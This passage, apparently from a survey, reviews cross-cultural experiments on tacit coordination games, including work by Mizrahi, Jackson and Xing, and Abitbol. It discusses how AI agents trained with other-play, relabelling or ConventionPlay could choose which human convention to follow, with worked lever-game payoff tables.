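A live trial can show whether an agent plays as one population expects. An agent used in many places will also meet partners from other populations, who may expect something else. Its designers then have to decide whose expectations it should follow.

### The same boards in Israel and China

*Collectivism-individualism* (Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman, 2020) compared 93 students at Ariel University in Israel with 95 at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Each student saw boards with two squares and some circles, and assigned every circle to a square. Two players scored a point if their assignments matched for every circle, and the students knew that their partners came from their own university. Ten of the boards were the same for all students.

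Over these ten boards, two Israeli students drawn at random matched 52.07% of the time and two Chinese students 52.04%. The averages hide large differences on single boards:

| Board | Israeli pairs matching | Chinese pairs matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 79% |
| 6 | 53% | 42% |
| 7 | 74% | 49% |
| 9 | 34% | 48% |

The Chinese and Israeli students had equal averages across the ten boards. The Chinese students did better on seven boards, but the Israeli students' leads on the other three were large enough to cancel the difference. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude from the seven boards that the Chinese students were the better coordinators, which the equal averages don't support. The data do show that a board can be easy for one population and hard for another.

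Players of this game mostly put each circle in the nearest square, keep neighbouring circles together, or give both squares the same number of circles. Board 7 is symmetric, and none of these rules singles out an answer. The Chinese students split about evenly. If the board has two candidate answers, as a chance rate of one half implies, about 85% of the Israeli students chose the same one. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that Israelis treat the right-hand side as focal on such boards.

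An agent that gave that answer would match 85% of the Israeli students and half of the Chinese students. No other answer would match more of the Chinese students, so following the Israeli habit doesn't reduce the agent's matches with them. A designer has to choose between two groups only when both have a habit and the habits differ. The matching rates can't show how often that happens, because two groups could each agree perfectly among themselves and never match each other. This experiment had no mixed pairs.

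Mizrahi and colleagues also sorted the students by how often each one used the three rules. In both countries, the students who matched well favoured either the nearest square (28% of the Israelis and 47% of the Chinese) or equal numbers (37% and 36%). Another 13% of the Israelis and 17% of the Chinese followed no rule. The remaining 23% of the Israelis used the rules inconsistently and matched moderately well, and the Chinese sample had no such group. Students therefore differed a good deal within each country, and most types appeared in both.

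Knowing a student's country slightly improved predictions of how well that student would match, cutting the average error from 0.039 to 0.033 and raising the share of variance explained from 89.8% to 90.3%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore recommend that agents built to coordinate with people take cultural background into account. But their model predicts how often a student will match, and an agent would need to know which answer the student will give.

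### Other comparisons

Populations can also respond differently to payoffs. *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (Jackson and Xing, 2014) reports an online game with over 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Two players could agree on either of two very unequal divisions of money or on an equal one with a slightly lower total. Players in India chose the unequal divisions significantly more often than players in the United States. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Jackson is an external professor, people also coordinated better within their own culture and predicted the other culture's choices poorly.

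Other researchers found little difference. In *Tacit coordination and equilibrium selection*, Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson (2011) took a game that groups players by how much they contribute and repeated it in Iceland. Players there behaved much like those in the country where the game was first run.

In *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, Abitbol (2009) asked 199 people from 45 countries slightly reworded versions of Schelling's questions. They were members of an online community built around the TED talks, and he didn't pay them.

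| Answer | Schelling's respondents | Abitbol's participants |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 86% | 69% |
| Upper-left square of a four-by-four grid | 59% | 18% |
| Noon as the time to meet | nearly all | 30% |
| The bridge on a map | 88% | 25% |
| Two equal piles | 88% | 83% |

The equal piles, which a player can find from the structure of the puzzle, lost almost no support. The upper-left square, which depends on something like reading direction, lost most of its support. The bridge doesn't fit this pattern, because it also stands out as the only one on the map.

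Abitbol reports no significant differences between broad cultural groups within his sample. The p-value for one of his nine tests, on the meeting time, is just below his threshold, but at least one of nine independent tests would fall below it by chance more than a third of the time. Telling some participants that their partner came from another culture also made no significant difference. With so few people in each group, he could easily have missed real differences. He suggests that a universal human ability to coordinate may give rise to shared culture, and not only the reverse.

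Within one population, people's choices can also change with their partner. *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant* (Gächter, Starmer and colleagues, 2021) tested 308 Swiss army officer candidates at the end of a four-week course. Some received a photograph of a classmate they had lived with during the course, and others received one of a stranger. Each then played six games, trying to make the same choices as the person in their photograph.

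Closeness raised the chance of matching on "write down any year" from about 24% to 43%, but only in the first of the experiment's two waves. In the same wave, it lowered the chance of matching on a pie with three equally good slices from about 52% to 40%. It made no clear difference in the other four games. When asked for a Swiss town, 63% of both groups in the first wave wrote Bern, the capital and the site of the course. Before the experiment, Gächter and colleagues noted that friends might have more focal points to choose from, which could help or hinder them. They ask readers not to generalise from the results until someone replicates them.

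### Two places or two experiments

Bardsley and colleagues ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants in one city seemed to reason as a team, while those in the other seemed to predict what an unreflective partner would choose. We could attribute this to a difference between the two populations only if both groups had received the same tasks, instructions and payments. If any of these differed, we can't separate the effect of the population from the effect of the experiment's design.

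Small changes in procedure can affect people's answers as much as a change of country. When Zuckerman and colleagues reversed the order of "heads" and "tails" in their question, the share choosing heads moved by 32 points, nearly twice the gap between Schelling's respondents and Abitbol's participants. Abitbol also worded his questions differently from Schelling's, and his participants answered on a website for no prize, so his table can't isolate the effect of culture.

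To separate the effect of the population from the effect of the task, researchers would run every version of the task in every city. If people reasoned as a team in both versions but only in one city, the difference would be due to the population. If people in every city did so in one version and nobody did in the other, it would be due to the task. Mizrahi and colleagues came closer to this design by using the same boards in both countries, but they compared students at one university in each, who may differ in much besides nationality.

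### Roads and card tables

Driving sides are a much clearer case, because nearly everybody in a country drives on the same side and a driver who crosses a border knows when the convention has changed. Members of a Hanabi community also share a published system, but players from different communities can meet on the same website, where nothing shows which system a stranger uses. The H-Group's players deal with this by naming a level before the game.

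The two cases also differ in whether a program can derive one convention from the other. Left-hand driving is the mirror image of right-hand driving, so flipping the scene turns one into the other. The discarding habits of the H-Group and Referential Sieve aren't related in this way, so a program that has seen only one can't get the other by relabelling.

The consequences of mistakes also differ. A Hanabi player who misreads a partner loses a life and may learn which system the partner uses, but a driver has to know the convention before meeting the first car, because a wrong guess could cause a collision.

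### When partners may be people or programs

The lever game shows what a designer gains by following a human habit when some partners don't share it. Suppose a share *h* of an agent's partners are people, and the rest are other-play agents that always pull the 0.9 lever. Of the people, a share *s* pull the red lever, which is worth 1 point, and a share *u* pull the 0.9 lever. The agent meets each partner once and can't tell which kind it is.

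Pulling red earns *hs* on average. Pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9(*hu* + 1 − *h*). Red is therefore better when

*h* > 0.9 / (0.9 + *s* − 0.9*u*).

With the earlier invented values of *s* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.2, this is 0.9/1.32, or about 0.68. The choice of lever then looks like this:

| Share of partners who are people | Pull red | Pull the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
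| 68% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Red is the better choice only if people outnumber the programs by more than two to one, because the programs are more predictable. Each program adds 0.9 to the expected payoff advantage of the 0.9 lever, while each person adds only 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42 to the advantage of red.

Now suppose the people come from several cultures of equal size, each with its own salient 1-point lever, and nobody pulls another culture's lever. If there are two cultures, red attracts only 30% of people. The 0.9 lever still attracts 20%, because in this example every culture has some people who ignore labels.

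| Number of equal cultures | Red, if all partners are people | 0.9 lever, if all partners are people | Share of people above which red is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.18 | never |

Adding a second culture cuts the gain from following a human habit from 0.42 to 0.12, even when every partner is a person. With four cultures and still only human partners, the agent does best to ignore the labels, even though most people follow one.

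An agent that could identify its partner would earn more than one that always chose red or always chose the 0.9 lever. If 80% of partners are people, split equally between two cultures, and the rest are programs, red earns 0.24 and the 0.9 lever earns 0.32. An agent that could recognise both the programs and the two cultures would earn 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

### Training with relabelled partners

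If the game lasts more than one round, an agent can work out its partner's convention from what the partner does. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train agents to do this with the same relabellings that other-play uses. Other-play uses them to remove codes that depend on a label, whereas here the agent trains with partners that have already finished learning and keep their codes. Before each game, the program gives the learning agent a random relabelling of the task. A partner that uses red to mean "discard" then seems to use green in one game and blue in the next, so the agent has to work out which colour means "discard" in that game.

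The first experiment used a two-round game with ten levers, each worth 1 point. Each partner pulls the same lever in both rounds, and the agent sees the partner's first pull before the second round. The training partners used only five of the levers, while the test partners used all ten.

| Training | Score with the five training partners | Score with all ten partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best response | 1.2 | 0.6 |
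| With relabelling | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The ordinary agent guesses among five levers in the first round and copies its partner in the second, for an expected score of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 points. With the ten test partners, it matches one time in ten in the first round and, in the second, correctly copies only the half it has seen before. The agent trained with relabelling is prepared for any lever, so it scores 0.1 points less than the ordinary agent if its partners use only five.

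Hammond and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with one partner, with six, or with all but two of a collection, then tested them with the partners left out of training. The partners came from the two kinds of self-play that had produced the most colour codes.

| Number of training partners | Self-play with the simplified action decoder, without and with relabelling | Independent Q-learning, without and with relabelling |
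|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15, 9.12 | 11.52, 11.84 |
| 6 | 13.09, 15.40 | 15.04, 16.08 |
| All but 2 | 14.69, 16.34 | 15.34, 15.95 |

Agents trained with six relabelled partners scored at least as well as agents trained with ten or eleven unaltered ones. Relabelling made no significant difference when the training partners were other-play agents, which already treat the colours nearly alike.

The agents trained with relabelling also gave fewer colour hints, because a partner from these collections might react to one in any of several ways. This hurt their play with off-belief agents, which rely on colour hints to identify their cards. Experienced human players also use colour hints heavily, so giving fewer of them might hurt an agent's play with people too. Hammond and colleagues presented the method at a 2025 workshop as a way to help agents adapt to diverse human conventions, but they tested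 it only with programs as partners.

The method covers driving sides, which is one of Hammond and colleagues' own examples, but not the differences between Hanabi communities.

### Partners who can also adapt

When two agents each copy the other, neither leads, and they may keep failing to match or settle on whatever they happened to match on, even if both know a better convention. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train agents to find out whether a partner can change convention and, if so, to lead it to a better one. They give the example of a new chef, who can fit in with the way a kitchen already works or propose a better division of tasks to colleagues who may not be able to follow it.

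Their training has four steps:

1. They train a varied set of agents by self-play, each of which learns one fixed convention.
2. They pair these agents with one another and group those that score alike with the same partners. Each group counts as a convention, so the designer needs no list of symmetries.
3. They train a second set of agents. Each learns to follow several of the conventions, but never all of them.
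4. They train the final agent with partners from both sets. It must discover whether its partner has one convention or several, and which.

They tested the result in three tasks: a matching game of 20 rounds, a game in which two agents must meet at one of six landmarks, and a simulated assembly job. The table gives normalised scores for the version that found conventions by spectral clustering, when every convention has a different value. In each column, "best other" is the highest score among the existing methods they tried.

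| Task | Fixed partners: best other, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best other, ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 37.4, 36.6 | 48.1, 52.6 |
| Landmarks | 56.5, 60.6 | 53.7, 66.1 |
| Assembly | 44.3, 44.7 | 14.5, 53.7 |

Sriraman and colleagues summarise their results as a gain of 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and a loss of up to 5% with fixed ones. The loss was larger (74.3 against 81.3) in an assembly job where only some conventions differed in value, although scores there varied a good deal between training runs. The large gain with adaptive partners in the assembly job came mostly from failures of the other methods, whose agents and partners often waited for each other to commit.

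The loss with fixed partners comes from probing. When a partner in the matching game stuck to the least valuable convention, most other agents joined it within three rounds. ConventionPlay's agent did not join it for three to six rounds, and scored less than it could have in each of them.

People may react worse than programs to an agent that deliberately mismatches for several rounds. Brookings describes an experiment with 122 high- and low-caste men in ten Indian villages, in which researchers found cultural differences in whether players took a loss caused by another person's move as an insult. The agent might do worse with people who take such losses as insults. Sriraman and colleagues tested only artificial partners.

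### Whom to match

When an agent has one chance to coordinate and its partners differ, its designer has to choose which convention it follows. Suppose all the partners are people, 70% from a culture that favours the red lever and 30% from one that favours a blue lever. As before, 60% of each culture pull their own salient lever and 20% pull the 0.9 lever.

| Agent's rule | Points with a majority partner | Points with a minority partner | Average |
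|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull red | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Guess the partner's culture, right 80% of the time | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Pull red 70% of the time and blue 30% | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Always pull the 0.9 lever | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

An agent can **match the majority**. It will do this if it is trained to predict what an arbitrary person will choose, or if its training records come mostly from one community. It needs no information about its partner, but people from the minority earn nothing, which is less than they would earn with an agent that ignored all labels. They can do better only by learning the majority's habit. If the records come from one website, the apparent majority may just be the group that kept the best records.

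**Matching the present partner's group.** Mizrahi and colleagues favour using a partner's cultural background to choose the convention. On average, this beats matching the majority only if the agent identifies the culture correctly more than 70% of the time, which is the majority's share here. Even then, members of the majority lose out whenever the agent guesses wrong. The rule is worst for people who don't behave like the group the agent assigns them to, and the differences within both of the study's samples suggest there would be many of them. It also does little for a small community whose habits nobody has recorded.

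One option is to **follow no group's labels**, as other-play does. Its agents treat the two cultures alike and work best with other programs, but in this example they earn 0.18 with everybody. The agent that chooses red 70% of the time and blue 30% does as well with the minority and better with the majority. Ignoring labels is therefore fair but reduces earnings when every partner is a person and there are few cultures. It becomes more attractive as the number of cultures or the share of programs among partners grows.

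Ignoring labels can also favor one population's choice. In Jackson and Xing's game, an agent that treated the two players as interchangeable couldn't tell the two unequal divisions apart, since swapping the players turns one into the other. It would choose the equal division, which players in the United States chose more often than players in India did.

Sriraman and colleagues object to other-play because people don't always choose what its agents choose, and instead settle on conventions shaped by their circumstances and past interactions. Their own training gives every convention equal weight. This protects rare conventions and raised scores by up to 40% in a test where the partners were spread evenly over the conventions. But when a population is divided 70 to 30 between red and blue, equal weights make the two look equally good in a single round. The agent might then settle on blue,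 which earns 0.18 on average, compared with 0.42 for red.

Designers can avoid some of this by having the agent announce its convention, which helped people in Hu and Sadigh's small trial. The person then has to adapt, which is easiest for people who already know a similar system and can read the announcement.
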